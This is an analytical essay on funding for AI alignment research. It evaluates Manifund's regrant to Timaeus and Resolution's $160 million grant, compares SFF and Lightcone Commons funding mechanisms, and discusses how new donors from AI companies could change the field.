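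In June 2026, people from Timaeus and from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a non-profit called Sequent, which *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) described as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. Two weeks later, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would be renamed Resolution because another start-up was already called Sequent. In July, it received a $160 million commitment, about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a non-profit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Of that, $108 million is firm, and Resolution will get the other $52 million if it hires well enough and needs the computing power.

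### The 53-fold return

Manifund estimates what the first regrant would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund reports as its total regranting budget to date.

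The 20% is a guess that Manifund calls conservative. Four of the seven founders Resolution named came from Timaeus, so a headcount would give 57%. But Coefficient Giving described the grant as support for an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. It did not mention Timaeus. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the regrant no longer covers Manifund's budget.

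Manifund also leaves out dilution. When a start-up sells shares to new investors, the earlier investors own a smaller part of the company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself every year, but doesn't reduce the 2023 investors' stake for the later sales. If that fraction were 20%, sales in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would leave those investors with about half (0.8³) of their original stake.

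| Version of the calculation | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets 57% of the credit | 152 | $21.8 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27 | $3.8 million |
| Only the firm $108 million counts | 36 | $5.2 million |
| 20% dilution in each later year | 27 | $3.9 million |

Each row changes only one assumption. The results differ by a factor of nearly six, and several would still be excellent returns for an investor.

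A more basic problem is that the $160 million is the cost of research that Resolution has mostly yet to do. A start-up's price reflects what investors expect to get back, while the size of a grant mainly reflects what the grantee plans to spend. Manifold's *How to spend 100x more on safety*, a set of talk notes, lists grants being "budgeted to cost, not value" as a pitfall. An organisation that needs a lot of computing power will receive a large grant, whether or not its ideas are better than those of a mathematician who needs almost no equipment.

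The research also has not yet paid off in the way its backers hope. Resolution wrote at its launch that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory had changed how developers train the largest models, and that all of its own bets could fail. Coefficient Giving's decision is good evidence that well-informed people think the work is promising, but the 53-fold return would be the same even if the bets failed.

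Manifund picked Timaeus because it had succeeded. Comparing the best hit with the cost of the whole program, as Manifund does, is still fair if a few hits are supposed to justify all the spending. But one hit among 201 projects is weak evidence of how often the next cohort will include another. Some of the 201 were bound to end up connected to something large, and Manifund might have told the same story about a different project.

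### Would the money have come anyway?

Richardson, who reviewed the grant for Manifund in 2025, thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. He credited the regrantors with getting it started several months sooner and making its finances more secure. The 2023 proposal supports his view, because the team had already sent broader applications to SFF and Lightspeed Grants. SFF's list for that year also includes a $20,000 speculation grant to the organisers of the summit where the founders developed their agenda, so a Speculator already knew their work and the regrantors may not have been the first to support it.

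Hoogland disagrees in part. He said the regrant was the first research money they had received, and he was "pretty sure" that it played a significant role in winning grants from SFF and others. He knows those applications better than any outsider, but he was thanking a funder, and he can't know what SFF would have done without the regrant.

Suppose, as a middle view, that the regrant raised Timaeus's chance of surviving to 2026 by ten percentage points. If that survival is worth Manifund's figure of $32 million, the regrant produced $3.2 million in expected value, 22 times its cost. It would need to have raised the chance by about 16 points for its expected value to match Manifund's entire budget. If SFF was almost certain to pay that autumn, the benefit was mainly the head start.

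Manifund thinks even a head start is very valuable. It cites *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, so doing safety work three months earlier could matter a lot. That depends on whether the later work also happens three months earlier. Timaeus's first papers probably did come out sooner, but Resolution may not have been founded any sooner, because that also depended on Irving's team leaving government and on AI models becoming good enough to help with theory, which Resolution thinks happened only recently.

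Resolution's grant adds little to total funding for alignment theory if Coefficient Giving would otherwise have spent the money on similar work elsewhere. But Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main constraint is its own staff's time. In that situation, a regrantor adds more by helping a new team become ready for a large grant than by paying for work that a large funder was about to support.

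### Two smaller first grants

Robert Long received $7,200 in 2023 because Joel Becker thought Long's situation was absurd. Long was a leading expert on AI consciousness with contacts at the top laboratories, yet he was unsure whether he should ask them for a desk and access to their models. The grant let him do research for five weeks instead of applying for jobs, and in his final report he called it "absolutely clutch". A year later he founded Eleos AI, whose funders include Macroscopic and Longview. Eleos carried out the first welfare evaluation that a developer had officially commissioned for a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.

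Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500 from Chen and Marcus Abramovitch in July 2023. It began as a game about what individual parts of a neural network do, and became a set of free interpretability tools that researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use. It later received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and two other funders. In 2024, SFF recommended $133,000 for Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

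Dividing later funding by the first grant is a poor way to judge how much the first grant helped, because a smaller first grant gives a larger multiple. Eleos has raised at least 277 times what Becker paid Long, a far higher multiple than Timaeus's, but Becker's grant covered only five weeks' pay, a small part of what it takes to found an organisation. Long's case is still better evidence than Neuronpedia's that regranting can help unpopular work, because interpretability was already popular when Neuronpedia began.

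### Early grants that led to less

Manifund asked an AI system to rank its past regrants and took most of its published successes from the top of the list. It has not published a comparable account of alignment projects that ran out of money. We also can't learn much yet from the seven unusual projects in the 2025 cycle, because those grants are all less than two years old.

SFF's annual lists let us follow some theoretical and unorthodox groups for longer. The table shows each group's main-round recommendation, or its speculation grant where that was larger. The 2023 column includes Lightspeed Grants.

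| Recipient | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | None listed | $103,000 | $593,000 |
| Topos Institute | $70,000 | $213,000 | $220,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | None listed | $260,000 | $235,000 |
| James Payor | $266,000 | None listed | $210,000 |
| ALTER | $339,900 | None listed | $82,000 |
| Orthogonal | $713,000 | None listed | None listed |

Orthogonal, which tried to specify an AI system's goals mathematically, is the clearest case of early support that did not last. It received a $275,000 speculation grant in 2023, but that year's Recommenders gave it nothing. Its other $438,000 came from Lightspeed Grants, and SFF's next two lists don't include Orthogonal. This doesn't prove that anyone refused it funding, since it may not have applied or may still have had money.

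Support for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute lasted, but it came mostly from Speculators, whose enthusiasm the Recommenders did not share.

Speculators gave the Topos Institute $70,000 in 2023, when the Recommenders thought it should get only $4,000. A year later, a different panel recommended $213,000. Someone who judged the first grant in 2023 by whether other funders agreed would have called it a mistake. Because settlement happens only once, a Speculator who made a similar grant today would get no credit for it if a later panel supported the organization.

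ALTER's record is also mildly encouraging. It hosted the mathematician whose work was funded by the one clear theory grant from the FTX Future Fund's regrantors, and it raised $339,900 in the year after that fund collapsed. Its later support was much smaller and was interrupted. A researcher who needs a steady income might reasonably leave during such a gap, even if funding later resumes.

### Funder chicken

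A project that every funder likes can still struggle to find money, because each funder waits for another to pay. Chen recalled this "funder chicken" among the regrantors considering Timaeus.

Game theorists study a similar problem as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n funders each value a project at v, any one of them could pay its full cost c, and they can't talk to each other. If each funder pays just often enough that the others gain nothing by switching between paying and waiting, the chance that nobody pays is

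(c / v)^(n / (n − 1)).

For a project worth twice its cost, the chance that nobody funds it is 25% with two funders, 42% with five and 46% with ten. Giving budgets to more people can therefore make a project everyone likes less likely to get funded. Manifund's regrantors talk to each other, so they should do better than this, but a busy regrantor can still easily read a good proposal and assume a colleague will fund it.

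A public commitment from one funder breaks the deadlock. Once Evan Hubinger, Hoogland's former mentor, had funded Timaeus and explained why, the other regrantors knew that the project would go ahead and could see how much more money it needed. Hoogland thought this openness also helped with later funders, because they could easily see who was backing the work and why. Speculation grants don't publicly name the person who made them, so they may not have the same benefit.

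Donors who miss an endorsement's caveats can also give it more weight than the endorser's knowledge justifies. In 2024 Adam Gleave commented favourably on Timaeus's second request. He praised the team's execution but warned readers not to defer to him on the research, which he had not had time to evaluate. He was somewhat sceptical of it because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little. He also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally.

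Large funders also hold back when they expect another funder to pay. In a discussion of Manifund's calculation, one commenter recalled that SFF evaluators were less willing to support projects they expected Coefficient Giving to fund. The commenter proposed that large funders repay whoever gave first, so that the prospect of later funding becomes a reason to give early.

### A central funder and faster theory

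The history of Timaeus also supports a less favorable view of regranting. Coefficient Giving made by far the largest grant for alignment theory and confirmed it only six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project, another centrally run program, reached £27 million in total support for alignment research when UK AISI announced its first 60 grants. A researcher seeking ten years of salary would sensibly start with funders like these.

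However, the founders Coefficient Giving backed already had long records. Irving built his at major laboratories and in government, without regrants, while Timaeus built its record on smaller grants during the seventeen months before Open Philanthropy also began funding it. Resolution also cites the two teams' experience of working together as one of the main reasons for combining them. Timaeus's theory may show when during training developers should intervene, while Irving's team studies how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves and so decide what the intervention should aim for. Coefficient Giving could fund that combination in 2026 partly because other funders kept Timaeus going in 2023, and SFF's Recommenders deserve at least as much credit for that as Manifund's regrantors.

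Resolution also argues that alignment theory no longer has to be slow. AI coding agents have been able to run experiments since late 2025, and by June 2026 frontier models were producing new mathematics, including a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem. It considers theory especially useful for automated research because proofs can filter out bad ideas that experiments alone would miss. It expects that some ideas from long-horizon agendas, such as the mathematical theory of agents, could improve existing language models well before anyone completes those agendas.

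If this is right, a program that would have needed ten years of salaries in 2023 might now need two or three, and a few regrants could cover more of it. But Resolution's plan for fast theory calls for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and it may try to raise over a billion dollars if automation works, largely to pay for AI models. Developers may also refuse to share their strongest models with groups that lack good security, and a lone theorist with $40,000 can't provide that security.

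Resolution doubts that automation will work in time. When Resolution launched, models still lacked the best human researchers' judgment, particularly about which theorems are worth proving, and some of the models' mistakes are very hard to catch. So it wants to recruit experienced people whose judgment can guide the models, and does not plan to train researchers who need much mentoring. It worries that this could harm younger researchers by recruiting people who might have mentored them. Its grant includes a small regranting budget, which it plans to spend on alignment research outside Resolution and on services the whole field shares.

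## Could a different design favour slow and unusual work?

SFF's settlement rule reduces a Speculator's budget when the Recommenders dislike her choices, and a typical Manifund regrant covers only a month or two of a theorist's salary. A donor could change both and still let individuals decide what to fund. Lightcone Commons divides money among projects in much the same way as SFF, and Oliver Habryka has already changed several of SFF's rules for use there.

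### How funders on Lightcone Commons split costs

Each evaluator writes a "funding order", which gives money to her favourite project until her second choice becomes an equally good use of the next dollar, then funds both until a third is as good, and so on. Funders write similar orders, but they can rank evaluators as well as projects. A funder can let one fully trusted evaluator direct all their money, or skip the evaluators and choose the projects themselves.

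According to Lightcone Commons, funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $1 million and wants to give a project up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and wants to give it up to $150,000. The smaller funder pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and the larger pays $75,000. The larger funder then pays the last $50,000 alone, for a total of $125,000. If only the smaller funder had wanted the project, it would have paid $100,000, four times as much.

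Each backer therefore pays less for a popular project, while a lone backer pays the full amount. This can still help unpopular research, because evaluators can spend what they save on popular projects on unpopular ones, though an evaluator whose favourites are all unpopular saves nothing. For example, suppose an evaluator with $300,000 to direct wants up to $400,000 to go to a well-known testing laboratory, her first choice, and up to $200,000 to a theory group that nobody else likes. On her own, she would spend everything on the laboratory. If other evaluators with $2.7 million between them also want the laboratory to receive $400,000, she pays only a tenth of that, or $40,000, and can fund the theory group in full.

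The rule is mainly a response to funder chicken, in which each funder waits for others to pay first. Lightcone Commons argues that start-up investors want to be first, but charitable funders want to be last because the more others pay for a project they all value, the more money they have left for projects only they value. A funder can still hide her interest in a popular project and let others pay for it, but a small funder would save little by doing so because her share of the cost is small anyway.

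Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant. Habryka can refuse to process a grant through the platform's own non-profit or company, but the funder can then pay the grantee directly. Manifund's staff and the FTX Future Fund's staff both kept a veto, and some FTX regrantors seem to have spent effort guessing what the staff would accept. Removing the veto avoids that guessing but also removes a check on harmful projects. That seems worthwhile when the grant pays a mathematician's salary, but less so when it funds research that could make dangerous AI systems easier to build.

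Two smaller changes also help unconventional researchers. Individuals can apply without first finding a charity to host them, and applicants who accept a matching pledge get no automatic advantage. One commenter welcomed the second change because much matching money would have been given anyway.

### What evaluators earn and what they can ignore

An evaluator receives 2% of the money that funders direct through her, and Lightcone Commons takes another 3%. An evaluator who handles $1 million therefore earns $20,000. Habryka expects evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours preparing, then 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round, so her pay for the first round would be at most about $330 an hour.

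The evaluator can keep her income even if other evaluators dislike her choices, as long as some funder still trusts her. But her fee is the same $20,000 whether she recommends two organisations or 25 researchers at $40,000 each, and 25 researchers take much longer to assess. The fee therefore slightly discourages the small grants that independent theorists usually need. Funders may also find a list of familiar organisations easier to trust.

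Evaluators can ignore applications outside their interests, so a specialist could rank only theoretical projects. This saves time for busy evaluators. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he had not had time that season to renew his public guide to non-profits. But nobody has to evaluate an application that fits no one's interests. SFF has traditionally assigned each application in a round to at least one Recommender.

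Habryka also intends to drop SFF's requirement that a project receive a speculation grant before evaluators consider it on equal terms. He listed the rule among the parts of SFF's process that dissatisfied him, but didn't give a more specific reason. When a commenter pointed out that Recommenders can add applications by hand, Habryka welcomed the exception but said he still couldn't tell applicants that a speculation grant was optional in any meaningful way. SFF asks every Recommender to skim every application, so it needs some way to limit the number. Habryka's platform has less need for a limit because evaluators can skip applications.

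Without this filter, a project that all 40 or so Speculators overlooked can still reach an evaluator. However, the platform has a softer filter, because Lightcone's staff read each application when it arrives and rate it from one to five stars. A commenter asked whether the staff's criteria would determine which projects get funded. The ratings could influence funding even without giving the staff any formal power, because an evaluator facing hundreds of applications will probably start with those with the most stars.

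Evaluators can also see one another's funding orders by default. That lets them correct mistakes, but it might make their choices more alike, since reviewers in the experiments by Lane and colleagues changed their scores after seeing other people's.

### Direct grantors and their budgets

A funder can give a direct grantor a budget to spend immediately and on her own. The funder decides how closely to check each grant, from reviewing it personally to not checking it. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates the project at least that much, the first $10,000 of that allocation goes back into her budget instead of to the project.

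The project ends up with the same amount as it would at SFF, but the person who made the early grant gets back a different amount. The table uses the earlier example, in which the main round recommends $100,000 for a group, each dollar is worth 0.5 first dollars, and the normaliser is 3.

| Early grant | Change in a Speculator's budget | Change in a direct grantor's budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | +$25,000 | $0 |
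| $100,000 | +$50,000 | $0 |
| $150,000 | $0 | −$50,000 |
| $300,000 | −$150,000 | −$200,000 |

A direct grantor can't make an automatic profit, but she doesn't need the evaluators to rate the project highly. If the round's dollars were worth only 0.2 each, a Speculator who gave $50,000 would get back $30,000, while a direct grantor would get back the full $50,000. This makes direct grants safer for projects that only one evaluator likes, provided that evaluator has enough money.

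They are riskier for projects that no evaluator will support. At SFF, a Speculator can cover losses on unpopular grants with gains on others. Suppose instead that a direct grantor starts with $400,000 and spends her whole budget every round, with 25% going to projects that the next round rejects. She gets back the other 75% each time, so after four quarterly rounds she has about $127,000 left unless a funder adds more.

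Habryka encourages funders to add more to a grantor's budget when evaluators judge her earlier choices highly impactful or when her project almost made the cut. A partial refund for near misses means she loses less when a moderate risk fails, but it does little for heterodox research, because a project that evaluators think is misguided will rarely come close.

The evaluators also decide sooner than those at SFF. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions after two or three weeks on average. Faster decisions help researchers who would otherwise take another job, and let grantors reuse their money sooner. But evaluators will judge long-horizon research before it has produced anything.

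More importantly, funders on Lightcone Commons can keep refilling a grantor's budget even if every evaluator disagrees with the grantor's choices. At SFF, the settlement formula largely determines whether a budget is refilled. A Lightcone Commons donor who wants to support an unpopular agenda for ten years can do so through someone she trusts, though the platform doesn't require or particularly encourage this.

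### Who paid for the first round, and who judged it

At the launch, Lightcone Commons listed the following tentative pledges, which funders could still withdraw.

| Funder | Pledge | Share of listed money |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million | 41% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million | 21% |
| Anonymous donor | At least $3 million | 12% |
| Another anonymous donor | At least $2 million | 8% |
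| LTFF | About $2 million | 8% |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million | 8% |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 | 1% |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 | Under 1% |

Tallinn and Moskovitz, who together paid for SFF's 2026 main round, account for 62% of these pledges. Caleb Parikh, who runs both LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, was one of the first evaluators.

Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. It is still unclear how much of the money went to long-horizon or heterodox research. If such work received 8%, as it did in SFF's 2025 round, that would be about $3.6 million of the roughly $45 million expected.

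The choice of evaluators gives some reason to expect continuity. Four of the seven confirmed at the launch were already Speculators: Habryka, Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Mowshowitz and Soares had also been Recommenders in SFF's 2025 round. Yudkowsky and Soares know the mathematical theory of agents unusually well, so applicants from that tradition should find someone who understands their work, though researchers with other unfamiliar ideas may not.

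Funders can bring in their own evaluators, but Habryka selects the rest. He named several people he hoped to recruit, including Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and the journalist Kelsey Piper. By November he had recruited one of them, Ngo, whose Manifund grants had included two small alignment theory projects.

A donor who wants to support one subject can also reserve money for it on the platform. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a fund sponsored by Ought, the non-profit that received the FTX regrantors' largest AI grant. Each application also enters the standard round. Another donor could create a similar fund for the theory of agents, and applicants it turned down could still receive money through the standard round.

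### Choosing people who disagree with the funder

Most funders choose grantmakers whose judgment they share. A donor could instead look for people who want the same outcome but expect different research to achieve it. She might ask candidates which well-funded agendas they think are mistaken, and give budgets to those with convincing answers.

Tallinn has come closest to this. Habryka says Tallinn recruits people he respects who see the world very differently, then gives them a lot of freedom. The resulting grants range from alignment research to a campaign for the legal rights of rivers. But much of that variety is between causes, so a donor interested in alignment would have to look for people who disagree about alignment itself.

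Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone's earlier scheme, shows that different judges can fund different work even when the main donor is the same. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, about five evaluators, chosen in collaboration with the funders, judged applications, and Tallinn supplied most of the money. Lightspeed was Orthogonal's largest supporter in 2023, while SFF's Recommenders, also allocating mainly Tallinn's money, gave it nothing that year.

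Appointing a few regrantors who favour long-horizon or heterodox alignment research could have a large effect. If Manifund gave a fifth of its money to regrantors who spent half their budgets on such research, and the other regrantors still spent 9%, as in the 2025 cycle, the overall share would rise to about 17%.

The donor would have to fund projects she thinks will probably fail, and she will be right about some of them. She also risks choosing people who are contrarian but not knowledgeable. She can reduce this risk by choosing people who have done good research in the agenda they favour, but such people usually have friends working on it too. As with Lightcone's own regrants, she would have to accept some conflicts of interest to get informed disagreement.

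### Judging later, and protecting budgets until then

SFF could keep its first settlement and add another a few years later. This might make a large difference for grants like the $70,000 that Speculators gave the Topos Institute in 2023. Under the current rules with a normaliser of 3, those Speculators would recover at most $12,000, because that year's Recommenders wanted to give the institute only $4,000.

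If a later panel, as favourable to Topos as the 2024 one was, valued the original grant at half its cost, a second settlement would be worth $105,000. If SFF weighted the two settlements equally, the Speculators would recover up to $58,500 and lose $11,500 instead of $58,000. This would reward them for predicting what informed people will think in several years rather than what a panel will think in September, which is much closer to rewarding good research.

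None of the schemes revalues early grants in this way, although Manifund's look back at Timaeus is an informal version. The main drawback is delay. A Speculator who was right in 2023 might not have her budget restored until 2028, when her knowledge of the field could be out of date. Judges would also find it hard to separate the first grant's effect from the effects of whatever came after it. Judging by results too strictly could make Speculators avoid difficult problems, because a well-chosen ten-year program can still fail.

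A guaranteed minimum budget would let people wait longer for their grants to be judged. In the earlier settlement example, one Speculator's grants were worth a tenth of their cost, which left her with $120,000 after one round. If SFF guaranteed her $200,000 in each of the next two rounds, refilling her budget would cost $80,000 the first time and $140,000 the second.

SFF would be paying that $220,000 to someone whom the Recommenders had twice judged a poor grantmaker. Most people in that position probably are poor grantmakers, so guaranteeing everyone's budget would waste a lot of money. A three-year term would limit the cost, and SFF could offer the guarantee to a few Speculators with expertise that the Recommenders lack. Manifund has no formula that cuts a regrantor's budget after an unpopular grant, but its regrantors have no guarantee either, because they depend on donors and staff to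 renew their budgets.

### Budgets that last for years

A regrantor can't promise a mathematician five years of support from a one-year budget. Chen estimates that five years of work would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per person, so Manifund's entire 2025 spending would have supported three to seven people for that long. A serious program for long-horizon research would therefore need much larger budgets or far fewer grants.

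The clearest example of a longer regrant is the FTX regrantors' support for a mathematician at ALTER for up to three years. Coefficient Giving's commitment to Resolution is much larger and partly conditional. A regrantor could similarly pay for two years and promise three more on the condition that the researcher keeps working on the problem. The condition should allow a change of direction, because theorists often discover that their original plan was wrong.

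A donor who commits money for five years can't move it to something better in the second year. That is a serious drawback in a field where AI systems now prove important theorems, because a plan made in 2026 may look wasteful by 2028. Long commitments also make a regrantor's early mistakes more expensive. They seem most justified for a researcher whose work the regrantor already knows well.

Lightcone Commons is poorly suited to such promises. Funders can join and leave freely, and after each round they are committed only to paying its grants within two months. Moskovitz's plan to give $10 million over the first year depended on the first round going well. The evaluators are steadier, because Habryka wants them to stay for many rounds and keep updating the same list. A theorist could have the same evaluator's support for years, but that evaluator would have to persuade funders again every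 three months.

### Paying early backers afterwards

Regrantors get little back when a project they supported succeeds. Large funders could change that by repaying whoever gave first. Lightcone Commons does this for direct grants, but only if evaluators support the project in the next round.

Simple repayment over a longer period would be cheap, since all of Timaeus's 2023 funding came to about $600,000, or 0.4% of the grant to Resolution. But it would do little for a regrantor who backs projects that are unlikely to succeed. If she backs ten equally expensive projects, each with a one in ten chance of success, she would on average recover only a tenth of her budget. To keep her budget the same size, later funders would have to pay ten times what she gave to the project that succeeded. In Timaeus's case, that would have been about $6 million, still under 4% of Resolution's grant.

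If the money could only go into new grants, nobody would get rich from it, and people who had spotted a good project early would have more to give. This design would reward unorthodox choices better than settlement does, because a backer could profit from an agenda that was unpopular at first. She would still get nothing for valuable work that remained unpopular.

Large rewards would also encourage regrantors to rush into projects that were about to get major funding anyway. Someone who gave $10,000 to a famous researcher's new institute a week before its first big grant would collect $100,000 without having helped much. The later funder would have to judge whether each early grant made a difference, and Hoogland and Richardson's disagreement over Timaeus shows how hard that is even for a single project when most of the facts are known.

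### New donors from the AI companies

All of these designs need money, and much more may be coming. *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes Nan Ransohoff's rough estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees intend to give an extra $37 billion a year. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the new funding at $40 billion a year and tied it to the two companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public.

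Most of this money will presumably go to causes other than AI safety. But if 1% of it reached schemes like these, they would have $370 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. If 8% of that went to long-horizon and heterodox research, it would come to about $30 million, more than ten times what SFF recommended for such research in 2025. Funding could therefore grow greatly even if funders' preferences stayed the same, though the field may not have enough good theorists to use the money.

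Whether new donors help agendas that existing grantmakers reject depends on whose judgment those donors follow. If 100 donors with $1 million each all put the same three evaluators first on Lightcone Commons, those three will direct $100 million and the field will have no new judges. If each donor brings in a different evaluator, the range of judgment could widen a lot.

At first, I expect donors mostly to fund the kinds of research that already get funded. Of Ransohoff's three sources, only Anthropic's employees are a large group of people who decide separately, and they share an employer. Busy donors often ask friends to manage their giving, according to Lightcone Commons, and an Anthropic employee's friends are likely to include other AI researchers. People who have seen current methods succeed may also be slow to fund researchers who think those methods are a dead end.

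Regrantors from the laboratories have a more varied record than this suggests. At Anthropic, for instance, Hubinger was an early backer of Timaeus and Perez supported Forethought. Employees also have less to fear from other funders when they give away their own money, as Manifund's self-funded regrantors would. A few unusual donors among hundreds could support a small field.

All this money would still depend heavily on one industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so these older donors might lose much of their money at the same time as the new ones.

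Another comment in Chen's post suggests this may not matter, because funding would be worth much less in that world. That seems wrong for long-horizon research. If a crash came with slower progress in AI, a ten-year program would have more time to be useful, but its funders might no longer be able to pay for it. Donors who want this work to continue could set aside several years of salaries in cash while their shares are still valuable.
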